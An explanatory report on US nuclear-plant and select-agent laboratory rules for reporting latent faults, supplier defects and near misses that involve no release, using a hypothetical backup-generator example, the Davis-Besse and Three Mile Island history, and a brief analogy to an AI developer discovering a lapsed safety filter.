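# Nuclear and biosafety rules for reporting safety-significant events without any release

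## What it means to report danger before anything is released

Nuclear plants and high-containment biological laboratories in the United States must report some dangers to the government even when nothing has escaped and nobody has been harmed. A safety system that would not have worked, a defective part from a supplier, an attempt to climb the fence or a missing vial may each create a legal duty to report, sometimes within hours. Congress and the regulators have built up these duties since the 1970s because the faults that make an accident possible often exist for weeks or years beforehand, and people who know about them can fix them. Companies that build advanced AI models now face a similar question about what to disclose and to whom when a safeguard fails without causing harm.

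### A generator that would not have started

In a hypothetical nuclear plant, the reactor needs electricity even after shutdown because pumps must carry away the heat its fuel still gives off. The electricity normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, either of two diesel generators, A and B, can carry the load alone. The operators test each generator once a month by starting it, and one morning A does not start. A technician finds a closed valve in the line that feeds compressed air to the starter. Maintenance records show that a crew shut the valve three weeks earlier and forgot to reopen it. She opens it and the generator runs. The grid did not fail during those three weeks, so nobody needed the generator.

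The shift manager should know about the fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, might want to know whether the same crew left other valves in the wrong position. Plants with the same generator and maintenance procedure could check their own equipment. People who live nearby have some claim to hear about it too. But the technician has already fixed the fault, a report takes up engineers' time, and a regulator who receives many such reports may overlook the one that matters.

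The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text, gives two purposes for the reports the agency requires from plants, which are to help it respond to emergencies and to apply operating experience to the running of plants. The closed valve matters only for the second purpose. Experts at headquarters check the written reports for weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, and the agency can then warn the rest of the industry. The NRC also lists cutting unnecessary reports of little safety significance among the objectives of its rules, so it accepts the objection about burden, at least in part.

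### Barriers, functions and limits

A barrier is anything that people rely on to stop a hazard from causing harm, such as a steel vessel, a lock, a written procedure or a software filter. Nuclear engineers arrange barriers in layers, an approach they call defence in depth. The NRC's glossary entry *Defense in depth* describes multiple independent and redundant layers, so that safety never depends on one alone. In a blog post, the NRC (2016) traced the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War and quoted a 1957 report by its predecessor agency. According to that report, even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

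In defence in depth, safety layers back one another up, so most failures of a single layer cause no harm. A plant that has lost two layers looks the same from outside as one that has lost none, and outsiders can learn of the failures only if someone inside reports them.

"Defense in depth" is too loose a phrase to serve as a legal test. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people in the field have not always used or defined it consistently. Reporting rules therefore use narrower terms, such as "safety function", which means a job that must be done to prevent or limit an accident. The rules name four safety functions, reproduced in *Event Report Guidelines*, the NRC staff's 2013 guidance on plant reports: shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing residual heat, controlling the release of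 radioactive material, and mitigating the consequences of an accident. Generator A performs none of these by itself, but it powers the pumps that remove residual heat.

A plant's design basis consists of the functions its equipment must perform and the limits that equipment must meet. Engineers derive both from a list of analysed accidents. If the list includes loss of grid power, the design basis includes the load a backup generator must carry. Technical specifications are licence conditions that turn the design basis into rules for daily operation. They state which equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it.

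Suppose the technical specifications of the invented plant allow it to run for three days with one generator out of service, but it ran that way for three weeks. The licensee, the company that holds the licence, must send the NRC a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering the problem, because the plant operated in a condition that its licence prohibited. It probably does not have to telephone the NRC as well. The NRC's rule on lost safety functions exempts the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system could have done the job, and generator B could have.

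Whether the licensee must also telephone depends on when B was out of service. If B was dismantled for an overhaul on the morning A failed its test, the plant had no working backup, and the licensee would have to telephone within eight hours as well as submit a written report. If B had been dismantled only for an afternoon in the second week, the written report would still cover the loss of both, but the telephone rule for lost safety functions would not apply, because it covers only what was true "at the time of discovery".

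Licensees can often argue that equipment which failed to meet its technical specifications would still have worked if needed. Commenters made this argument to the NRC, which rejected it in a Federal Register notice of February 2013. Under the NRC's interpretation, if a system covered by the rule unintentionally falls outside its specifications while the licence requires it to work, it can't reasonably be expected to perform its safety function, and the licensee must report the event. The duty to report therefore doesn't depend on working out how the equipment would have performed in an accident.

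### Events and conditions

An event is something that happened, such as a pump stopping, an alarm sounding, or a generator failing its test. A condition is something that was true over a period, whether or not anyone noticed. In the invented plant, the failed start is an event and the closed valve is a condition. Many of the NRC's criteria cover "any event or condition" of a given kind. If they covered only events, a licensee would not have to report a fault that had lasted for months without consequence.

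The timing of a report is harder to determine for a condition, since no one may have seen it begin. The NRC staff start the 60-day clock at discovery, which is generally the day a technician sees the problem, not the later day an engineer finishes evaluating it. Unless a particular criterion provides otherwise, an event is reportable if it occurred within three years of its discovery, even if it is long over. Engineers checking old design documents sometimes discover that a system could never have performed as the documents claimed, and the staff see no basis for treating such a discovery differently from any other.

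When someone uncovers an old condition that nobody had recognised, the licensee may need to investigate before it can tell whether the matter is reportable, and a company that would prefer not to know could drag this out. NRC staff expect the pace of the investigation to fit the safety significance, and expect a report once significant doubts arise about whether the equipment works. The NRC anticipated a similar tactic under a related rule, which gives licensees two working days to report information they have identified as significant for public safety. It warned that a licensee cannot escape this duty by never "finding" anything significant, because the steps it took to evaluate the information can show what it really thought.

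Accident research distinguishes latent conditions from near misses in the same way. A latent condition is an existing fault that would matter only if something else happened. The closed valve was one, since it would have mattered only if the grid failed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because a barrier held or by luck. The plant would have had a near miss if a storm had cut off the grid in the second week and generator B had started and carried the load.

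People often use "near miss" to cover latent conditions too, but organisations learn of the two in different ways. A near miss tends to attract attention because alarms go off and people remember it. A latent condition stays hidden until somebody tests, inspects or recalculates. The number of latent conditions a plant reports therefore depends partly on how hard its staff look for them, so a low number could mean either that the plant is in good order or that staff have stopped looking.

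### Two senses of "release"

In ordinary speech, and in most nuclear rules, a release means that something harmful has escaped to the public or the environment. For example, one NRC criterion requires a licensee to file a written report if the concentration of airborne radioactivity in an "unrestricted area", where the plant does not control access, averages more than 20 times the regulatory limit over an hour. An incident "without any release" is one in which nothing harmful reached the public or the environment.

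Biosafety rules use the word "release" differently. They apply to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as potentially severe threats to public, animal or plant health. *Notification for Theft, Loss, Release, or Destruction*, Oklahoma State University's guidance for its researchers, explains a release as an occupational exposure or an escape beyond the biocontainment area's primary barriers, such as a sealed and ventilated cabinet. If a researcher pricks her finger on a contaminated needle, she has had an occupational exposure, so the laboratory must report a release even though the pathogen never left the room.

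The required contents of the report fit this indoor meaning of "release". The Department of Agriculture's rule for plant pathogens, reprinted in FindLaw's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, says the laboratory must give the building and room from which the release occurred and the number of people potentially exposed "at the entity". A laboratory can therefore report an indoor accident as a "release" even if nothing was released to the public.

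### Who has to report

The NRC's index, *Reporting Requirements*, lists duties under thirteen parts of its regulations. Three groups of duties matter most for dangers without a release. Operators of nuclear plants must make immediate notifications by telephone within one, four or eight hours, and must submit licensee event reports. The NRC rewrote both requirements after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and trimmed them in 2000. Companies that supply nuclear plants must report defects in basic components, the parts and services on which a safety function depends. Licensees must also report security events, such as an attempted intrusion or a weakness in the systems meant to stop one.

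Two other sets of rules come from outside the NRC. The Department of Energy owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and oversees safety at most of its sites itself. It requires the contractors who run them to file occurrence reports, including reports of near misses. Laboratories that hold select agents must report theft, loss and release to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or to the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

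The nuclear rules are being revised under a presidential order of May 2025, which directed the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported in September that the proposals would update the requirements both for defects and for nonemergency events at plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives expected dates of 31 March 2027 for the final rule on these requirements and 12 January 2027 for a separate security rule.

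### The same question for an AI developer

A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can be in much the same position as the technician at the valve. Suppose one of its AI safeguards, the measures it relies on to keep its model from causing serious harm, is a filter that stops the model from helping people make pathogens. An engineer discovers that the filter did not run on requests from one app for three weeks. The company knows of no harm. Should it tell anyone, and how fast? Legislators have begun to write incident rules for such companies, but part of the difficulty exists regardless of the law. The developer has no technical specifications that set how well the filter must work or how long the model may run without it, and it is unclear whether another safeguard, perhaps a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards, should count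 as a backup in the way generator B does. The developer may also be unable to show that no user got help making a pathogen, whereas the plant's operators can be sure that the grid never failed.

### Five features for comparing the rules

Reporting regimes differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, who else may read it, and what happens to someone who fails to report.

The duty to report can depend on a plain fact or on a judgement. Under the federal rule for pathogens that threaten human health, as given in CustomsMobile's *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a laboratory must report a theft or loss even if it later recovers the material. The nuclear criterion for a plant in a "seriously degraded" or "unanalyzed" condition requires far more judgement. Its wording dates from reforms that took effect in 1984, and NRC staff were still clarifying it forty years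 later in a guidance supplement (LaFlamme, 2024).

The earlier a report is due, the less the plant or laboratory is likely to know about the event. In the first hour a shift manager may know only that a system has failed, and the root cause can take weeks to find. Both fields therefore split the report in two. Nuclear plants report by telephone within hours and in writing within 60 days, although many events require only one of the two. Laboratories must notify the government of a theft, loss or release immediately and send a completed form within seven calendar days.

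The report has to go to someone who can act on it. Nuclear plants call an officer at NRC headquarters over dedicated telephone lines. Telling the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the site, is not enough, even if the inspector found the problem, though some plant staff have believed it was. A laboratory that discovers a theft must inform law enforcement as well as CDC or APHIS.

People outside the regulator can learn from a report only if it is made public. The NRC publishes plant reports on its website, where other operators and critics of the industry can read them. Security reports require more caution because publishing one could reveal to an attacker which alarm does not work.

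An organization deciding whether to report has to weigh the penalty for staying silent against the consequences of reporting. The NRC can fine a licensee, and the government can deny, suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, as the section headings of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) indicate. A company that expects trouble whenever it reports has a reason to interpret every reporting trigger narrowly. The NRC reduces this deterrent a little by making mistaken reports easy to withdraw. According to the NRC training manual, staff on shift who are unsure whether an event qualifies will generally make the call, and the licensee can retract it later with an explanation. The retracted call stays in the agency's database with the reasons for withdrawing it.

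## The 1977 rule on supplier defects (10 CFR Part 21)

The closed air valve in the invented plant was one crew's mistake, which that plant could correct. A manufacturing defect is harder to contain because the manufacturer may have sold the same part to many plants, and a buyer who finds the defect cannot easily find out who else has the part. Congress addressed such defects in section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The act also abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and established the NRC, according to ELR's summary, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The NRC issued its rule under section 206 in June 1977 as Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

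### A duty on named people

Section 206, as set out in the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), places the duty to report on each individual director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies components for a regulated nuclear facility. They must "immediately notify" the NRC when they obtain information "reasonably indicating" that the facility or one of its basic components contains a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. The same duty applies to a breach of NRC requirements relating to such a hazard. They must report even if nothing has failed and they have no proof.

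Congress left the NRC to define "substantial safety hazard". The current regulation, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 2026), defines it as a loss of safety function large enough to cause "a major reduction in the degree of protection provided to public health and safety". The rule sets no numerical threshold for "major", so engineers have to judge whether a reduction qualifies.

Under Part 21, a deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in a procurement document, such as a purchase contract, so a supplier can find one by comparing the part with the order. A deviation becomes a defect if the part is a basic component, the supplier has delivered it, and an evaluation shows that the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard. A bad part that the factory catches before shipping is therefore not a defect under the rule.

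A part made exactly to a poor specification has no deviation, but it may still be defective. The definition of a defect also covers any condition involving a basic component that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in a plant's technical specifications.

For most existing plants, a basic component is a structure, system or component, or part of one, that affects a safety function needed to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or mitigate accidents that could expose people offsite to serious doses of radiation. The term also covers safety-related services, including design, analysis, testing and consulting, so a consultant's incorrect calculation can count as a defective basic component.

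### From a deviation to a notification

Suppose a manufacturer sells relays (electrically operated switches) for the circuits that start emergency generators. The order requires each relay to work at up to 60°C. After shipping a batch, the manufacturer's test engineer finds that the coil insulation softens at 50°C. This is a deviation, and the manufacturer must then follow the steps in eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* (2026).

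| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The firm evaluates whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard | As soon as practicable, and within 60 days of discovery |
| A firm that cannot finish in time sends the NRC a written interim report | Within the same 60 days |
| A supplier that lacks the capability to evaluate tells its purchasers or the affected licensees | Five working days after it determines this |
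| The firm informs a director or responsible officer of a defect | Five working days after it completes the evaluation |
| The officer, or someone the officer authorises, notifies the NRC by fax or telephone | Two days after the officer receives the information |
| The officer, or the authorised person, sends the NRC a written report | 30 days after the officer receives the information |

If the relay manufacturer used all the time allowed, it would finish its evaluation on day 60 and inform an officer around day 67. The NRC would receive initial notice around day 69 and the full report around day 97. Congress required notification "immediately" only once an officer has the information, and the NRC's rule gives the firm up to two months to evaluate the problem before informing the officer.

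The 60-day period can also start late. For a plant's own event reports, NRC staff generally count from the day a technician sees the problem, but Part 21 defines discovery as the completion of the documentation that first identifies the deviation. An engineer's suspicion therefore does not start the 60 days, and a firm that is slow to write up its test results gains time. The requirement to evaluate as soon as practicable doesn't prevent this delay, because it applies only to deviations the firm has already identified.

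An evaluation may take longer than 60 days if, for instance, the manufacturer has to age the relays in an oven to see how they fail. The interim report should then describe the deviation and give the date when the evaluation will be complete. The rule doesn't limit how late that date can be, but the NRC at least knows that a question is open and can ask for more information.

If the manufacturer finishes its evaluation on time and concludes that there is no substantial safety hazard, it does not have to tell the NRC. It must keep the evaluation for at least five years and let NRC inspectors see it. A wrong conclusion can therefore go unnoticed until an inspector reads the evaluation or the part fails. This is probably the weakest point in the procedure, since the firm that made the part also judges whether its own mistake is serious enough to report.

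Replacing the faulty relays doesn't remove the firm's duty to report, because the firm must judge whether the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard "were it to remain uncorrected". To the extent known, the written report must include a description of the defect and the hazard, the number and location of the affected parts, who is responsible for the corrective action, how long it will take, and any advice given to purchasers. Most of these details would be useful to a plant with the same relay.

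Several plants may have the same defective part, such as a relay. To limit duplication, the NRC excuses an officer from both evaluating and reporting a defect if the officer actually knows that someone has already notified the agency of it in writing.

### A supplier that does not know how the part is used

The relay manufacturer may know exactly what is wrong with its coils and still be unable to say whether the defect is hazardous, because that depends on how each plant uses the relay, and the manufacturer has never seen the plant's safety analysis. One customer may have put the relay in a cool room, in a circuit that has a backup. Another may have put it beside a hot engine, where it is the only thing that can start the generator.

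A supplier that determines it lacks the capability to evaluate a deviation must inform the purchasers or affected licensees within five working days of that determination, and they then carry out the evaluation. The supplier does not have to notify the NRC at this stage. Each purchaser is responsible for evaluating its own use of the part, so two plants can properly reach opposite conclusions about identical relays.

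A supplier can warn its customers only if it knows who they are. It must therefore keep a record of purchasers for ten years after delivery, and copies of the notices it sends them for five years. Nuclear plants operate for much longer than ten years. If the coil problem came to light in the relays' fifteenth year of service, the manufacturer could lawfully have discarded its record of purchasers.

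### Ordinary products in safety jobs

The NRC exempts suppliers of commercial-grade items from Part 21, but only for those items. Many parts of a nuclear plant come from companies that do not specialize in nuclear power. A plant may, for example, buy a relay that is also sold for use in factories and lifts. If Part 21 bound every manufacturer of such products, some would presumably stop selling to nuclear plants.

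Somebody else must take on the duty before the relay can be used for a safety function. This is done through a process called dedication, which is meant to provide reasonable assurance that the commercial relay will perform that function as well as one made under a nuclear quality-assurance programme. An engineer identifies the relay's critical characteristics, the properties that matter for its safety function, such as the temperature its coil can stand and how fast its contacts close. The purchaser or a third party then verifies them after delivery by inspection, test or analysis. It may also survey the supplier, carry out an inspection at the factory or study the product's past performance. Dedication is complete when the dedicating organisation designates the relay for use as a basic component.

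The manufacturer, an outside company or the plant itself can perform the dedication. From then on, that organisation must evaluate deviations in the relay, report defects and keep auditable records. The NRC does not allow dedication for nuclear plant parts whose critical characteristics cannot be verified without inspections during manufacture. A part with a hidden weld might be one example.

Dedication settles which organisation is responsible, but that organisation may not learn of later problems. If the catalogue manufacturer discovers the weak coils a year after the sale, Part 21 does not oblige it to tell anyone. It may contact the NRC voluntarily, and the NRC will withhold the identity of a person who does so, as far as the law allows. But the manufacturer may not know that one of its relays is in a nuclear plant.

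### Contracts and penalties

The NRC cannot easily track every workshop that makes part of a safety system, so it passes the duty along through purchase contracts. Since 6 January 1978, every organisation subject to Part 21 has had to state in its procurement documents for basic components, where applicable, that Part 21 applies. For example, a plant puts the clause in its order for a generator control panel. The panel's manufacturer puts it in the order for relays, if it buys them as basic components, and the relay manufacturer does the same for coils. Each firm must also post the rule, section 206 and its own reporting procedures where staff will see them, which gives factory employees some chance of knowing about the duty.

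Individuals as well as companies can be penalised. A director or responsible officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty. Responsible officers are the president, vice-presidents and anyone else with executive authority over the work, and they remain responsible even if they authorise a subordinate to make the notification. Wilful violations of most of the rule, including the notification requirements, can be crimes.

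The words "knowingly and consciously" protect officers who were never told, which gives careless or cynical executives some reason to avoid finding out. The main safeguard against this is the duty to inform an officer within five working days. The NRC can also penalise licensees and applicants for design certification who fail to give notice, without having to show that anyone knew. It can take enforcement action against an organisation that neglects its dedication duties. The civil-penalty provisions do not mention firms that only sell basic components, so officers' personal liability matters more at those firms.

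### Defects inside plant event reports

A plant operator that finds a defective part may also have to send the NRC a licensee event report about it. To avoid double reporting, Part 21 lets an operator meet its duties under the rule by evaluating the potential defect and appropriately reporting it under the event rules or the security rules.

The event report does not have to mention Part 21, however. The NRC acknowledges this on its web page *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, which lists 17 event reports, dated from 2017 to 2024, that identify a manufacturing defect with a possible or actual loss of safety function. In one from 2018, both emergency diesel generators of Unit 2 at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland were inoperable because their shared starting-air headers had lost pressure. Another, from the Perry plant in Ohio, attributes the loss of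 a safety function to a failed diode. An engineer at another plant who searched only the formal defect notices could have missed both. The list only partly solves this problem, because the NRC has not verified that any of these cases is a defect under Part 21 and does not require other plants to act on them.

The rules are less clear when a defect triggers no event report. Suppose a storekeeper at the plant finds a weak relay before anyone has installed it. No generator is out of service, so there is probably no reportable event, but the supplier has delivered a basic component that deviates from the order. The better reading is that Part 21 still applies unless the operator reports the defect under the event rules. An operator might argue instead that it met its duty by evaluating the relay under those rules and finding nothing to report. The difference matters most to other plants, which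 may have installed relays from the same batch. In a 2011 audit, the NRC's Inspector General linked the under-reporting of defects to this overlap between the two sets of rules.

Even a prompt notice may not prevent a failure. Flowserve, a valve manufacturer, issued a notice about its Anchor/Darling gate valves in 2013, and one failed at the LaSalle plant in Illinois in 2017. Part 21 requires the report to describe the corrective action and how long it will take, but sets no deadline for the plant to inspect or replace the part. Any such deadline has to come from the plant's other licence conditions.

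### Changes in 2026

The NRC amended Part 21 in March 2026 to fit Part 53, its new licensing framework for reactors, which NRC (2026) describes as open to designs not cooled by ordinary water. For plants licensed under Part 53, a basic component is any "safety-related" structure, system or component, or a part of one.

Under section 21.4, an interpretation of Part 21 binds the Commission only if its General Counsel issues it in writing or the Commission itself authorises it in writing. The section will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC invites public comment and then extends it, for at most five years at a time. A separate NRC proposal, *The Sunset Rule* (2025), also covers Part 21.

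A larger revision is pending. The White House office that reviews regulations received the proposal, numbered RIN 3150-AL45, on 17 July (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), and the NRC unveiled it on 11 September (Goldberg, 2026, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). A rulemaking schedule from the Health Physics Society (HPS) lists Part 21 in the planned scope of both this proposal and a separate rule for microreactors. Hale reports only that the NRC would "clarify and update" the defect requirements, which could mean a change as small as replacing fax notification or as large as redefining a defect. Because the proposal also covers plant event reports, the NRC could settle how the two reporting duties relate to each other. The existing definitions and deadlines remain in force until the NRC issues a final rule.

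## Three Mile Island and the licensee event report

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread their instruments. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC's present system of event reports is partly a response to that accident.

### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

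Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at both plants. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. A tank called the pressuriser, which has steam at the top and water below, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan describes an event at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, when he was the shift supervisor. The plant lost the feedwater that carried heat away from the reactor's coolant, so the coolant expanded and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. The valve should have closed once the pressure dropped, but it stayed open and the reactor kept losing coolant.

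The President's Commission that investigated Three Mile Island also examined this earlier event and found that the water level in the pressuriser had risen while the pressure fell. The rising level suggested that the reactor had plenty of water, but water was escaping through the open valve. The operators apparently trusted the level and interfered with the high-pressure injection system, the emergency pumps that replace lost coolant. About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, they closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and there were no serious consequences.

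On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island reactor was close to full power when its feedwater failed. The relief valve stuck open, and the operators again cut back the emergency pumps. This time more than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million in 2012. He classifies the accident as a "near miss", which makes sense only if harm means injury to people, since the accident ruined the reactor.

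According to the President's Commission, both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such events. Both had investigated Davis-Besse, but operators at other plants did not learn the right response from it. A stricter reporting duty on Davis-Besse would not have been enough, because the NRC already knew about the event. Someone also had to recognise that a similar event could be much worse at a plant running at full power, and tell the other plants what to do.

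### The rule that took effect in 1984

Before 1984, each plant's technical specifications listed its own "reportable occurrences". Some occurrences required prompt notification and a written follow-up, and others a written report within 30 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983) replaced these lists with a single set of criteria for all operating plants from 1 January 1984. The agency revised its rule on telephone notification at the same time.

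The NRC had originally planned to require equipment reliability data as well as event reports. The industry already had a voluntary database for this data, but too few utilities contributed to it. In January 1980 the NRC invited comments on making the database compulsory and received 44 letters, mostly opposed. That December it approved a compulsory system that would have combined the database with event reports. In June 1981 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that audits utilities, announced that it would manage and fund the database and judge its members partly on how well they took part. The NRC then dropped the combined system and limited its rule to detailed accounts of significant events, but warned that it might still regulate if participation stayed poor. This division probably helps explain why a plant can have a broken pump today without having to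 send the NRC an event report.

Utilities also complained about the work the new rule would create. INPO counted about 55 reactor trips (rapid shutdowns) a month across the industry that the proposal would make reportable. That came to about 660 extra reports a year, or 32 person-years of work at 100 hours per report. The NRC kept trips in the rule. It argued that they often accompany significant problems, that licensees already had to evaluate them internally, and that no longer requiring reports of less significant events would offset the extra work. It conceded on the deadline, choosing 30 days over the 15 it had also considered. The limit is now 60 days.

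Under the 1983 rule, an event's significance depended on what it could have led to. For example, licensees did not have to report every mistake by their staff, but they did have to report a serious error that could have disabled a safety function, even if somebody corrected it in time.

The original criteria also covered any plant "outside the design basis" or in a condition that its procedures did not address. Neither condition appears in the current list, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission amended in 2000 to reduce reports of little safety significance, according to its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000).

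### Dangers that count without a release

Section 50.73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Licensee event report system*, lists the current criteria for written reports. Only one of them requires radioactive material to have left the plant. Many of the others refer to a "train", a set of equipment that can do a safety system's job by itself. In the invented plant, generator A and its connections form one train and generator B forms another.

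One criterion requires a report when a plant has operated in a way that its technical specifications prohibit, such as running for too long with a generator out of service. When a test reveals a fault, it may be unclear when the fault began. The NRC staff's 2013 *Event Report Guidelines* let the licensee assume that it began at the time of the test, as long as the test was on schedule and there is no "firm evidence" of an earlier start. In one of the staff's examples, a standby component fails its 30-day test. The specifications allow seven days out of service and then eight hours to shut down. Records show that a crew assembled the component wrongly 30 days earlier, so it was out of service for longer than allowed and the licensee must report. Without those records, the licensee would not have to report under this criterion, which gives licensees some reason to avoid examining past maintenance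 closely.

If the test was overdue, the licensee must instead assume that the fault began when the test was due, unless firm evidence points to another date. The licensee therefore cannot make a fault appear more recent by testing late. The rule exempts breaches of administrative requirements, late tests that the equipment then passes, and conditions that a later change to the specifications made acceptable.

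Licensees must also report the start of a safety system, whether automatic or manual. The criterion applies to listed systems such as reactor protection, emergency core cooling and emergency generators, and exempts planned tests. The NRC wants to know about these starts even when everything works, because safety systems should not have to operate often. For example, if a technician calibrating an instrument causes a short circuit that cuts power to an essential circuit, and a diesel generator starts, the licensee must report the start even though the generator worked correctly.

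Another criterion covers any event or condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of a needed system, even if the function did not fail. The NRC staff give the example of a standby pump that seizes during a test because it contains the wrong lubricant. A second pump contains the same lubricant but has not failed, since nobody has needed it. The licensee must still report, because the second pump could reasonably be expected to have failed too. The staff also treat a human operator as part of any system that depends on the operator to act, so an operator's inaction can meet this criterion.

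Licensees have sometimes failed to report related failures because they considered each one separately. In a case the NRC raised with the industry in 1985, one control rod stuck during a test at power. Further testing found three more rods that would not insert and 11 that hesitated. The licensee treated each as a random failure and reported none of them. The common cause was oil in the air system that operated the valves. The NRC staff consider several failures of redundant parts reason enough to expect the loss of a safety function, even before anyone knows the cause.

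The exemption for the failure of a single component with a working backup applies only if the backup is "in the same system". If both emergency generators are out of service, a working grid doesn't exempt the licensee from reporting, because the grid is a different system. Some safety systems have only one train, and losing that train is reportable even within the time the technical specifications allow for the outage.

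A separate criterion applies when one cause disables two independent trains of a system, or one train in each of several systems. It applies even if a third train could have performed the system's function. At one plant, an emergency water pump failed its flow test, and a second pump failed three days later. Barnacles and other marine growth had clogged both, so the licensee had to report the failures under this criterion. A related criterion covers a single cause that could have prevented trains in different systems from performing their functions. It excludes normal wear and any shared dependency that naturally follows from the approved design.

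Licensees must also report serious degradation of the plant's principal barriers, which are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary that holds the reactor coolant, and the containment building. The same criterion covers an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degraded safety. Natural events, fires and other hazards must be reported if they posed an actual threat to the plant or significantly hampered staff in essential safety work, so a brush fire in a remote corner of the site does not qualify.

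These criteria do not require a licensee to search for every possible fault. When asked about unexpected interactions between systems, the NRC staff said that plants must report those they find in routine work but need not start a design study to look for more.

### The criterion that does need a release

The exception is the criterion for releases to air or water, which has a threshold of 20 times the applicable limit, averaged over an hour. If a release to air lasts 15 minutes at 100 times the limit, the hourly average is 25 times the limit and the licensee must report it. At 60 times the limit, the average is 15 times and the release falls below the threshold. A similar test applies to liquids where they enter a river or lake, excluding tritium and dissolved noble gases.

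In one case in the NRC staff's guidelines, a leaking tube let contaminated steam escape through a boiler vent. Rain washed the contamination off the buildings and into a storm drain, which carried it to a lake. The licensee had to report because the concentration entering the lake was above the threshold.

The NRC set the original threshold for reporting a release low, at twice the limits then in force, and explained that its main concern was not the effect on the public. Even a release of that size would mean that a good deal had gone wrong with the controls inside the plant. Even the release criterion is therefore partly a way to detect weak barriers.

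### Calls within one, four or eight hours

Section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, sets the rules for reporting events by telephone. A licensee that declares an emergency must tell state or local agencies, and the NRC immediately afterwards, no later than one hour after the declaration. The four classes of emergency range from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". For other events, the licensee must call as soon as practical, within a limit of one, four or eight hours depending on the event. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned in 2018 to change the requirements for non-emergency calls, but they are still in force.

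The table sets out the main duties under both rules.

| Event or condition | Call to the NRC | Written report within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour | Only if a written-report criterion applies |
| Deliberate departure from technical specifications to protect people in an emergency | 1 hour | Yes |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours from its start | If the plant completes the shutdown |
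| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor system, or should have, on a valid signal | 4 hours | If a written-report criterion applies |
| Unplanned trip of a reactor that is sustaining a chain reaction | 4 hours | Yes |
| News release or notice to another agency about a health, safety or environmental matter | 4 hours | No separate duty |
| Valid start of another listed safety system | 8 hours | Yes |
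| Seriously degraded barrier or significant unanalysed condition | 8 hours | Yes |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, if true at discovery | Yes |
| Major loss of the ability to assess an emergency or communicate offsite | 8 hours | No separate duty |
| Operation that the technical specifications prohibited | None | Yes |
| One cause disables independent trains | None | Yes |
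| Release above the 20-times threshold | None under this criterion | Yes |

The release criterion for written reports has no matching telephone requirement because the NRC deleted it from the telephone rule. The NRC would normally still learn of a serious release quickly by other means, such as an emergency declaration or a report under the separate radiation-protection rules, which have shorter deadlines.

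The reporting requirement for emergency cooling closely fits the mistake at Davis-Besse. It applies if water "should have" entered the reactor system, so operators can't avoid the call by turning off the pumps. In an example from the NRC staff, an operator locks out every emergency cooling pump after a genuine signal to start. No water flows, but the licensee must still call within four hours.

A signal is "valid" if it responds to real conditions in the plant. If an electrical fault starts a safety system, the licensee generally does not have to call immediately. It may still have to report the event, but it can telephone within 60 days instead of submitting a written report. Neither exception applies if the reactor trips while sustaining a chain reaction.

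### One generator, two generators and an old fault

The closed air valve in the invented plant affected only generator A. Changing a few details shows how much depends on the cause of a fault and when somebody finds it. Suppose the technical specifications require the plant to begin shutting down if one generator is out of service for more than three days, or both for more than two hours.

In the first case, generator A fails its monthly test because a fuel pump has broken. The test was on time, and nothing in the records suggests the pump broke earlier. Mechanics replace it the next day. The licensee doesn't have to call the NRC or send it a written event report, because the plant stayed within its three-day limit, generator B could have supplied the power, and there is no sign of a shared cause. The attempt to start A doesn't count as a reportable start of a safety system because it was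 part of a planned test.

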